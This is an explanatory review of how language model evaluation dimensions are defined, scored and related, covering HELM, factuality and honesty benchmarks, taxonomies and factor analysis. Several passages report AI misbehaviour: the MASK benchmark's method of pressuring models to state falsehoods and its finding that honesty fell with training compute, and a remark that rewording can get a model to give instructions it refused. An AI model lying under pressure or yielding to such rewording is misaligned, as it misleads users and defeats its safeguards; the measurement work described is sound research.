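# Dimensions of language model evaluation: how they are classified, how they depend on each other, and which to measure first

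## What an evaluation dimension is, and four ways dimensions can depend on each other

An evaluation dimension is a quality of a language model that people want to measure, such as factuality, safety or speed. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text and then produces text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Evaluating a model means measuring how well it works, how it behaves and what it costs to run. Developers evaluate their models before deciding whether to release them, businesses evaluate models before buying, and governments do so mostly because of risk. All of them care about several dimensions at once.

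A dimension is distinct from any test of it, much as a patient's health is distinct from a blood-pressure reading. Dimensions also overlap. A model may score high on "safety" partly because it knows more, and training that makes a model more cautious may make it less useful.

### From a quality to a score

Evaluators cannot observe factuality directly. They can only observe things like whether a model gave the right birth date for a painter. Social scientists have the same problem with ideology and democracy, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a four-level scheme from them. The first level is the background concept, the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word. The second is an explicit definition, which narrows the concept. The third is the instruments (questions, marking instructions, formulas), and the fourth is the measurements themselves. The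 scheme separates the debate over what a concept means from the question of whether an instrument measures it well. To measure how far a chatbot demeans social groups, for example, someone must first decide which groups and which turns of phrase count, and people without technical training can join that debate. Only then can someone test whether a given classifier finds those phrases reliably. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (2024) reduces the same idea to a template with four blanks: the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. One of its examples is the prevalence of stereotyping in the outputs of a search assistant as deployed in the United States.

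Factuality illustrates these steps. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) limit the term to recalling facts without a search engine or a document. Their benchmark, a fixed test, has 1,000 questions with short, checkable answers. Each question is an item; one concerns the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim (24 June 1896). A second language model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The metric is the rule that turns these marks into a numerical score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.6, the highest of the models they tested.

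The metric here is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model got right and the percentage it got right among those it attempted. For percentages x and y, the harmonic mean is 2xy/(x + y). If model A attempts all of 100 questions and gets 50 right, both percentages are 50, and so is its F1. If model B attempts only 60 of the 100 and gets 45 right, its percentages are 45 and 75, and its F1 is about 56. Model B gets fewer questions right but scores higher because it skipped 40 questions and was right more often on the rest. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, still uses this benchmark and metric.

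The same model can score differently depending on choices made while building the benchmark. Haas and colleagues started from an older test of 4,326 questions. When they had cut it to 1,073, they began accepting numerical answers within a stated range, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4. They then dropped 73 of the easier questions to leave room for future progress, and the score fell to 55.6. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests the same kind of recall with 2,104 questions, selected because they interest ordinary users and have answers in Wikipedia. The two benchmarks measure the same dimension but may rank models differently.

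Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for construct validity. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Some benchmarks also measure extra skills by accident. About a fifth required a particular output format, so a model could reason correctly and still lose marks for its formatting.

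### Capability, propensity and the terms that build on them

Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do, regardless of ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive arrangement but fail to produce it because it tends to give certain jobs to men or to younger people, and making it better at scheduling would not correct that tendency.

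The two also differ in mathematical shape. In item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, the chance that a model with capability θ succeeds on an item of difficulty b is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1, and a sets how steeply it climbs. When capability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and extra capability always helps. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and multiply two curves:

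P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The resulting curve rises and then falls, so success is likely only inside a band. Suppose a model prefers red and must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference is enough. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capabilities. Under this formula, a capability is therefore the special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success.

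Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted task success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. How much propensities add seems to depend on the task. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the gain to one propensity in particular, the habit of answering without the necessary information, and to benchmarks such as those where half the questions can't be answered from the supplied passage.

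According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation, in the narrower sense of "safety", measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be, rather than specific capabilities. The guiding question is "did the model do the right thing?" By this definition, whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a question about capability, even though the answer matters a great deal for safety. Propensity and capability are hard to separate in practice. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wants to know the appropriate dose of a drug, and a model that does not know the dose can cause harm without having any harmful tendency.

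Other writers define safety more broadly. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, contrasts it with general evaluation of accuracy, fluency and reasoning, but counts truthfulness and robustness as parts of safety, along with toxicity, ethics and bias. Two laboratories' "safety scores" can therefore measure largely different things.

"Alignment" is an even looser term. It usually means that a model's behavior, or the aims behind it, match what its developers, its users or society want, and these groups do not always want the same thing. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks as often relying on contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness". Romero and colleagues prefer the term "propensity", partly because it is less loaded than "alignment".

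Factuality and honesty are easy to confuse, but a factual (or truthful) statement matches the world, whereas an honest one matches what the speaker believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure the two separately. They first give a model a reason to state something false, such as a task in which the truth about the US poverty rate in 2020 would be inconvenient. They then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They measure accuracy by comparing this belief with the facts, and honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief. Evasive replies do not count as lies. The method assumes only that a belief is a stable answer given without pressure. It needs some such assumption because, as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out, honesty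 has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

Technical quality covers a working system's speed, cost, fluency, and stability under small changes of input. It overlaps with other dimensions, including safety. A model that gives a different answer when a user rewords a question has a technical fault. If the rewording gets it to supply instructions it had just refused to give, most people would call the fault a safety problem.

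### Dependence that evaluators build in

Writers who call two dimensions "interdependent" can mean any of four kinds of dependence. Two of the four come from definitions and scoring rules, so they exist before anyone tests a model.

One dimension can contain another by definition. A model can't reliably give true answers without knowing them, so a test of truthfulness is partly a test of knowledge. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it misreports a belief it has. A test that checks only whether the output is correct does not distinguish the two. Bean and colleagues see a similar problem in tests of commonsense reasoning, which draw on background knowledge, and recommend testing that knowledge on its own first and adjusting the scores.

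A scoring rule can also link two qualities that are separate in principle, such as knowing many facts and recognising the limits of one's knowledge. The table shows how the two invented models from above score per 100 questions under four rules.

| Rule | Model A (attempts 100, 50 right) | Model B (attempts 60, 45 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 50 | 45 |
| F1 | 50 | 56 |
| Correct minus incorrect | 0 | 30 |
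| Correct minus four times incorrect | −150 | −15 |

Model A wins under the first rule and loses under the rest. The last rule comes from *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before they answer. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 4(1 − p) for answering and 0 for declining, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above 0.8. A guess can never lose points if errors carry no penalty. Under the 4-point penalty, even a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both A and B.

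Real rankings shift in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scores models on 6,000 questions with an index that subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-5 at its high setting was more accurate than Claude 4.1 Opus, with 39% right against 36%. But GPT-5 gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 81% of the questions it did not get fully right, so its index works out at roughly −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models, at 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. These figures are already out of date. On a version of the test updated in November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

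### Correlation across models and the effects of training

The remaining kinds of dependence are facts about models, and people mistake one for the other constantly.

Correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two quantities move together, which here are models' scores on two benchmarks. A value near +1 means that models with high scores on one benchmark tend to have high scores on the other, a value near −1 means that they tend to have low scores on the other, and a value near 0 means that neither score helps much in predicting the other. Ordinary correlation measures how close the points, one for each model, lie to a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, first replaces each score with the model's rank on that benchmark, so it is unaffected by differences in scale or by how far one model is ahead of the rest. For n models without ties, it equals 1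 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and describes such benchmarks as heavily correlated. Qualities that sound alike can also correlate in opposite directions with the same variable. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty.

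The 27 models differ in much more than computing power. They come from different companies, which used different data and different methods of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The figure therefore does not support the conclusion that further training would make a given model less honest. Ren and colleagues attribute higher honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning.

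An invented example shows how badly this inference can fail. One company makes large models and pays no attention to honesty. Further training raises one of its models from 70 to 80 on capability and from 40 to 45 on honesty. A second company makes small models and works hard on honesty. Further training raises one of its models from 40 to 50 on capability and from 70 to 75 on honesty. Across the four resulting models, the rank correlation between capability and honesty is −0.6, almost exactly the figure Ren and colleagues report for computing power. Yet training for capability raised honesty in both companies. Conversely, if every developer improves its coding data and its safety training in the same year, coding and safety scores will rise together across models even if neither affects the other.

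Training effects are therefore a separate kind of dependence, in which a change made to improve one quality alters another in the same model. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Kalai and others, argue that benchmarks that reward guessing reinforce overconfidence during post-training, the stage after a model's initial learning from text. If so, a developer who pursues a higher accuracy score may also get a model that states more falsehoods. But this is an argument about incentives, and their own test compares finished models. To establish a training effect, a researcher has to start from one model, train copies that differ only in the part of training being studied, and measure both qualities in each copy. Even then, the result applies only to that part of training and that starting model, and another method of reaching the same goal may have a different side effect.

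Evaluators disagree about how to organise dimensions that depend on each other in so many ways. Some think they should measure and report many dimensions separately, because a model can be strong on one and weak on another. Others think a few underlying factors, which statistical methods such as principal component analysis can extract, explain most of the differences between models. A third group thinks the choice of dimensions should start from the harms a model might do and the uses people have for it.

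## The view that models should be measured on many separate dimensions

People who favour long lists of dimensions point first to failures that don't show up in an accuracy score. In 2022 researchers at Stanford University tested language models on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had the third-highest accuracy, at 72.6%. When the researchers altered the text in small ways, such as adding typing errors, its accuracy fell to 38.9%. Real users often make typing errors, so anyone who chose the model for its ordinary accuracy would have got worse results than they expected.

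*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) gives other examples from the same project, HELM. OPT, a model from Meta, predicted the text of tweets better than any other model tested, but it did much worse on tweets in African American English (2.114 bits per byte, where lower is better) than on tweets in White English (1.506). An average over all the tweets would not show this difference. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers leaned towards common prejudices when the question gave too little information to answer it. All these models are now obsolete, but the argument depends only on the general point that a model can be accurate and still be poor in some other way that matters.

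Users also differ in what they need. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which fictional companies sell models to 17 kinds of user. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe each model, and six weights that add up to 1 describe each user's needs. Leaving aside cost and accidents, a user's satisfaction is the weighted sum of the model's six numbers. Here are two of the companies at the start of the simulation, with the needs of two kinds of user.

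| | Reasoning | Coding | Knowledge | Safety | Communication | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion Labs | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Apex AI | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Software developer's weights | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Hospital system's weights | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Orion scores higher on five of the six dimensions and has the higher unweighted average. The software developer should choose it, since satisfaction is 0.44 with Orion and 0.38 with Apex. For the hospital the figures are 0.45 and 0.50, so it should choose Apex. Dave and colleagues set the weights by hand, after reading surveys of what each profession uses AI for, and a real hospital might weigh the dimensions differently. But an average can mislead any buyer who cares a lot about one dimension, and the buyer can avoid this only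 if someone has published the separate scores.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The best-known short list comes from the AI company Anthropic. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, does it concisely, and asks for details it lacks. An honest assistant gives accurate information, describes its own abilities truthfully, and is calibrated, so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless assistant avoids offence and discrimination, declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences.

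Askell and colleagues chose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as criteria because they are "simple and memorable" and seem to cover most of what people want. They don't claim that the three are independent. When a user asks for help with a harmful act, helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and the best behaviour is a compromise. The criteria also lack sharp boundaries, since "honest" covers both factuality and honesty in the narrower sense. Because what counts as harm varies between cultures and situations, Askell and colleagues leave whoever deploys a system responsible for defining it.

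A broad term like "harmless" can hide failures, just as an accuracy score can. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao et al., 2023) examined data Anthropic had published for training models to be harmless, and found that violence came up extremely often while child abuse and self-harm rarely appeared. A model could score well on average over such data and still handle a conversation about self-harm badly. This is the main reason later lists are longer.

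### HELM: seven metrics for every use

Before HELM, most benchmarks measured accuracy, and separate tests measured qualities such as toxicity. Liang and colleagues wanted to measure every quality in the same situations where people would use a model, so they built a grid with uses along one side and qualities along the other.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" calls each use of a model a scenario, and defines it by a task, a domain and a language. One example is answering questions about Wikipedia articles in English. The paper takes its tasks from the topics of a 2022 conference on language processing, keeping those that ordinary users meet directly, such as question answering and summarisation. This led to 16 core scenarios, all in English.

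To choose which qualities to measure, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) collected 32 that researchers want from a system, drawn from the calls for papers of AI conferences. It then dropped every quality that an outsider could not measure by sending text to a model and reading the reply. Seven remained: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Privacy was excluded because testing it requires knowledge of how the developer built the model, and security because it depends on the wider system. The selection reflects what was practical to measure from outside in 2022 and does not imply that privacy matters less than toxicity.

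Each quality then needs a formula. To measure calibration, HELM sorts a model's predictions by confidence into ten groups of equal size and compares confidence with results in each group:

calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |share correct in group k − average confidence in group k|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in group k and n is the total. Suppose a group contains a tenth of the predictions, and the model is 90% confident on average in that group but gets only 70% right. The group then contributes a gap of 20 points, weighted by one tenth. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0 even if it is often wrong, because its confidence matches its accuracy.

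Robustness is a model's worst-case accuracy across several altered versions of an item, such as ones with typing errors. One measure of fairness works the same way, but the alterations change the wording to another dialect. This let the researchers measure fairness on data with no information about who wrote the text. Defining the metrics this way also ties both to accuracy, because a model that gets few of the original questions right can hardly do well on altered ones.

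HELM covers 98 of the 112 possible combinations of its 16 scenarios and 7 metrics. Most of the 14 missing combinations make no sense. For example, a model that only picks from a list of answers writes no text that could be toxic. The researchers left out others, such as robustness in long summaries, because they doubted that the results would be meaningful.

HELM also tested models under the same conditions. Before HELM, models had results, on average, for only 17.9% of its core scenarios, and the original papers for two prominent models, Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic, had no datasets in common. HELM gave all 30 models the same prompts with five worked examples and raised the coverage to 96%. Without common conditions, a long list of dimensions is of little use for comparing models, because any difference in scores could come from a difference in testing.

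### Surveys that sort the tests

By 2023 there were enough benchmarks for surveys to classify them. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into three main groups: knowledge and capability, alignment, and safety. The order roughly follows the steps toward deployment. An evaluator first asks what a model can do, then what could go wrong, and finally how it performs in fields such as medicine, law and finance, which the survey covers in a separate chapter.

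The capability group covers question answering, factual recall, reasoning and tool use. Alignment covers ethics, bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Safety covers robustness and risks the survey considers more profound, such as models that seek power. Robustness includes stability when a user rewords a question and resistance to deliberate attack. HELM treats the effect of typing errors as a separate quality, while this survey places ordinary disturbances in user input under safety.

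Liu, Yao and colleagues instead start from what would make people stop trusting a model. They asked how many applications would suffer if a model failed in some respect, and how much harm would follow, and they also drew on existing research. Reliability is on their list because false answers would damage almost every application except perhaps creative writing. The list has seven categories:

- **Reliability**, which includes misinformation, hallucination (made-up content) and sycophancy
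- **Safety**, which includes violence, adult content and violations of privacy
- **Fairness**, which includes stereotypes and unequal performance across groups
- **Resistance to misuse**, for example for propaganda or cyberattacks
- **Explainability and reasoning**
- **Social norms**, which include toxicity and cultural sensitivity
- **Robustness**, which includes resistance to attacks and to unfamiliar kinds of input

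These divide further into 29 subcategories. When the researchers tested several models on eight of them, the models with more alignment training tended to be more trustworthy overall, but the improvement varied between categories. They take this as a reason to measure in more detail. The evidence is modest, since it comes from a handful of models from 2023 and relies on what their owners said about the alignment training.

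The survey's categories overlap. For example, ChatGPT gave 8,900 as the answer to 300 + 200 × 190, but reached the correct 38,300 when the user asked it to show its steps. The survey classifies this as inconsistency, a part of reliability, but it is just as much a failure of reasoning, which is in a different category. The 29 subcategories can also serve as a list of risks from AI, which is how the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary of the survey, *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), presents them.

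### Lists from 2025 and 2026

More recent schemes divide models on quite different principles. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmark* that earlier taxonomies don't adequately cover professional expertise and practical use. Their own scheme borrows terms from human psychology and matches them to the stages of training. IQ is general knowledge and reasoning, which a model gains from its initial training on text. PQ, for "professional quotient", is skill at specialised tasks, which it gains from worked examples. EQ is agreement with human values, which it gains from reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. A fourth part, VQ, covers the model's economic, social, ethical and environmental value.

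The IQ-EQ-PQ-VQ dimensions match the stages of training only loosely. The scheme pairs EQ with reinforcement learning, but Dave and colleagues list reinforcement learning among the ways to improve coding and tool use, which hardly belong under EQ. Wang and colleagues cite HumanEval, a programming test, as a benchmark for professional skill in one passage and for general capability in another. The scheme also includes ethics in both EQ and VQ.

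Each of the six dimensions in Dave and colleagues' scheme is something that a developer can invest in separately and that public benchmarks measure. They say they do not assume that the six are statistically independent. Defining dimensions this way is useful for studying how companies respond to benchmarks, since a company has to decide how much to spend on coding data and how much on safety training even if the two are correlated.

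Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, cover only capabilities, but in much greater detail. Drawing on research on human cognition, they distinguish 14 domains and 91 subskills, arranged in layers from primitive to integrative. They then use the scheme to see what researchers study. Language and meaning accounted for 22.3% of papers and reasoning for 21.3%, while six of the 14 domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. A detailed list can thus show which areas are neglected, though the counts don't show whether those areas deserve more work.

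Other lists serve narrower purposes. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares ways of aligning a model by their effects on factuality, safety, conciseness, proactivity and diversity of answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) has a similar aim but uses four dimensions, including efficiency. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, proposes reporting three kinds of evidence side by side instead of a single safety score: capability, robust behaviour and the developer's openness about governance. Testing the model can't measure the last of these, because it is a fact about the company.

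The table compares the main schemes, including where each puts technical quality.

| Scheme | What it divides | Classes | Where technical quality goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | What people want from an assistant | 3 | Concise, efficient answers count as helpful; running costs have no place |
| Liang and colleagues | Results in each use of a model | 7 metrics across 16 scenarios | Robustness and efficiency are separate metrics |
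| Guo and colleagues | Kinds of test, on the way to deployment | 3 main groups | Stability falls under safety; speed and cost have no group |
| Liu, Yao and colleagues | Grounds for trusting a model | 7, with 29 subcategories | Split between reliability and robustness; speed and cost have no category |
| Wang and colleagues | Products of training, plus value to society | 4 | Economic and environmental costs fall under VQ |
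| Fang and colleagues | Capabilities | 14, with 91 subskills | Outside the scheme |
| Dave and colleagues | Areas for investment | 6 | Fluency is part of communication and resistance to attack part of safety; cost is separate |

The schemes divide different things, so their numbers of classes are not comparable. For example, fourteen domains of capability could all fit inside one of Guo and colleagues' three groups. Several of these lists, even long ones, also omit speed, which a business may care about.

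### One benchmark under many headings

TruthfulQA shows how much the choice of classification scheme matters. It tests whether a model gives the true answer where many people would repeat a popular mistake. Its questions cover common misconceptions in law, medicine, finance, politics and other subjects, and were designed to get wrong answers from a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

Evaluation projects and surveys classify truthfulness in different ways. HELM includes TruthfulQA as a question-answering scenario and discusses the results under knowledge. The best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, got 62.0% right, against 36.2% for the next best. Guo and colleagues place truthfulness under alignment, beside ethics and toxicity. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, also treat factuality as part of alignment, but the two surveys share several authors, so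 their agreement is not independent. Liu, Yao and colleagues place truthful output under reliability. TrustLLM, another project that tests trustworthiness, gives truthfulness its own heading. *The Scales of Justitia* counts truthfulness as part of safety, and Dave and colleagues use TruthfulQA as their real-world example of a safety benchmark.

TruthfulQA can reasonably be classified under knowledge, alignment, reliability or safety. Like any test of truthfulness, it partly measures knowledge. It also measures a model's propensity to state the fact rather than the popular mistake, which is why it fits under alignment. The reliability label makes sense for people who plan to depend on the answers, and the test has some bearing on safety because a false belief about medicine can injure someone. "Honest", from the list of three, fits less well because TruthfulQA doesn't compare answers with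 the model's own beliefs.

One solution is to let a benchmark belong to several classes in different proportions, as Dave and colleagues do in their simulation. Their benchmark modeled on TruthfulQA and BBQ is 80% safety, 10% communication and 5% knowledge, with the rest spread over the other dimensions. However, they assumed these proportions rather than estimating them from data. HELM discusses TruthfulQA under knowledge, which suggests that others would choose very different proportions.

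The category a test is placed in affects what people conclude from its score. Suppose a developer teaches a model more facts, and its TruthfulQA score rises from 40 to 60 while its other test scores stay the same. If TruthfulQA is one of four equally weighted tests in a safety category, the model's safety score rises by 5 points. If TruthfulQA is in the knowledge category instead, the safety score doesn't change. Readers of a scorecard therefore need to know which tests make up each category, especially when scores on a test might rise with general capability, as they might on TruthfulQA.

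### Completeness, weights and overlap

Critics of broad lists can fairly object that nobody has a rule for telling when a list is complete. Guo and colleagues and Liu, Yao and colleagues both disclaim full coverage. Liang and colleagues argue that it is impossible to consider every use and every quality, so evaluators should first set out everything they would like to measure and then show which parts they have left out. They list HELM's own gaps at length, including neglected English dialects, planning, and the use of models for spam and fraud.

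Reporting gaps makes a list more transparent, but evaluators can only report gaps in their original plan, and HELM's plan came from the topics of academic conferences. Liang and colleagues concede that asking a wider range of people might have improved it. Any list also needs regular revision because, as they point out, new technology creates tasks that nobody had thought of. For example, the use of software tools was not among HELM's core scenarios in 2022. It was a subsection of Guo and colleagues' survey in 2023, and by 2026 it was part of one of Dave and colleagues' six dimensions.

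Long lists of dimensions also come without weights, so when model A is better on some dimensions and model B on others, the list does not show which to choose. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* reports that being unable to define a satisfactory overall index hindered its comparison of alignment methods. Liang and colleagues answer that no single set of weights could suit everyone, and that the choice should depend on the user's values and circumstances. A company that wants to run a model on mobile phones, for instance, should give more weight to efficiency. They accept that single numbers can be useful, as GDP and calorie counts are, and that their own many results could overwhelm a reader. Their answer is sound, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to the user, who may know less about the tests than the people who ran them.

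Measuring many dimensions is also expensive, and it can mean measuring each one less thoroughly. HELM took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees to companies and about 19,500 hours of computing on specialised chips. Even so, it used at most 1,000 items from each dataset and only three random selections of worked examples, and it warns that some differences between models may not be statistically significant. Adding dimensions also doesn't make each score more reliable, and scores could depend heavily on the format of the questions. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, OPT scored 79.1% when each possible answer came in a separate prompt and 30.2% when they all came together after five worked examples.

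The objection that dimensions overlap is harder to assess. If two dimensions rise and fall together, reporting both may add little, and averaging them counts the same strength twice. HELM's results give this objection some support because accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models in every scenario, though part of that correlation must come from the formulas, which compute all three from correct answers. Defenders of separate dimensions can reply, as Dave and colleagues do, that dimensions need not be independent to be worth distinguishing. Liang and colleagues also found cases in which the most accurate model was not the most robust or the fairest. A buyer who relied on the correlation would miss TNLG v2's collapse on NarrativeQA, for example. The value of a long list of dimensions therefore depends on how common such exceptions are.

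## The view that a few underlying factors explain most scores

If exceptions like TNLG v2 are rare, most scores on a long scorecard are redundant, and a few numbers could replace dozens. Psychologists have argued about the same possibility since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained why. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that one statistical dimension, called a general factor, typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people across a set of tests. Its share is usually larger for language models.

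### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that best separates the models in a table. Here is an invented table of eight models and three benchmarks.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Coding | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 80 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

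The analysis first puts the benchmarks on the same scale by subtracting each benchmark's average (50 here) from its scores and dividing by the standard deviation (about 22.4), which measures how widely the scores spread. A score of 80 becomes 1.34 and a score of 60 becomes 0.45. Each benchmark now has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3.

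The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, which in this table is always 0.8. The analysis then gives each benchmark a weight, so that the weighted sum varies as much as possible from model to model while the squares of the weights add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and the process continues until there are as many components as benchmarks. The variance of each component is its eigenvalue.

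If k benchmarks all correlate at the same positive value r, the best weights are equal, at 1/√k each. The variance of the weighted sum then works out as

(1/k) · (k + k(k − 1)r) = 1 + (k − 1)r.

Dividing by the total variance, k, gives the share that the first component explains:

share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If every pair among three benchmarks correlates at 0.8, the first principal component explains 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance in standardized scores. This share depends on the number of benchmarks as well as on the correlation. It would still be 33% for three uncorrelated benchmarks, so the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many benchmarks were included.

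Because the weights here are equal, the first component ranks the models by their average. It gives models 2, 3 and 4 the same score, although model 2 is the best of them at maths, model 3 at coding and model 4 at knowledge. Differences like these make up the remaining 13% of the variance, and a programmer would need to consider them to choose between the three models.

### Factor analysis and the number of factors

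Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. With a single factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

zⱼ = λⱼf + εⱼ.

The model's position on the factor is f, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly the benchmark reflects that factor. The term εⱼ covers everything specific to the benchmark, including measurement error. If the εⱼ terms are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. Each loading in the invented table is therefore √0.8, or about 0.89, and the factor explains 80% of the variance.

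Principal component analysis gave 87% for the same data because a component also includes some of the variance specific to each benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, therefore prefers factor analysis to isolate what the benchmarks share. Some papers instead report a factor's share of the common variance, which excludes the variance specific to each benchmark. By that measure, the single factor in the invented table explains 100%.

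To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random tables the same size as the real one and keep only those factors whose eigenvalues exceed 95% of the corresponding random ones. Zhu applied this test to 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91 against a threshold of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor. But under a criterion that favors closeness of fit, the same data yielded four factors. Zhu also cites Maimon and colleagues, who used more permissive rules and counted eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

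When there are several factors, the scores do not determine a unique set of axes, because an analyst can rotate the factors without changing how well they fit. Analysts usually pick a rotation in which each benchmark has a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. They then name each factor after the benchmarks that load heavily on it, so a label such as "reasoning" is their interpretation of the result.

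### What tables of real scores show

Scores on different benchmarks are correlated, although many leaderboards assume that each benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability. *AI Cartography* (2026) calls that assumption naive. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. TruthfulQA and BBQ, a test of social bias, both loaded on the reasoning factor alongside maths problems. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models.

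Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic, but their result is less of an exception than it seems. The three factors correlate with each other, at up to 0.51. For 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56, the formula above gives a first component that explains about 58% of the variance. Rotation divided this shared variance among the three factors, but a researcher could have extracted a single number from the same table.

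Later studies with more models mostly report one large factor. In an influential study that Krakauer and Zhu both summarise, Ilić and Gignac (2024) described what they found as general achievement rather than intelligence. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) looked at models before fine-tuning, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) looked at more recent models.

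| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor: about 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | First component: nearly 80% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component: 79% |

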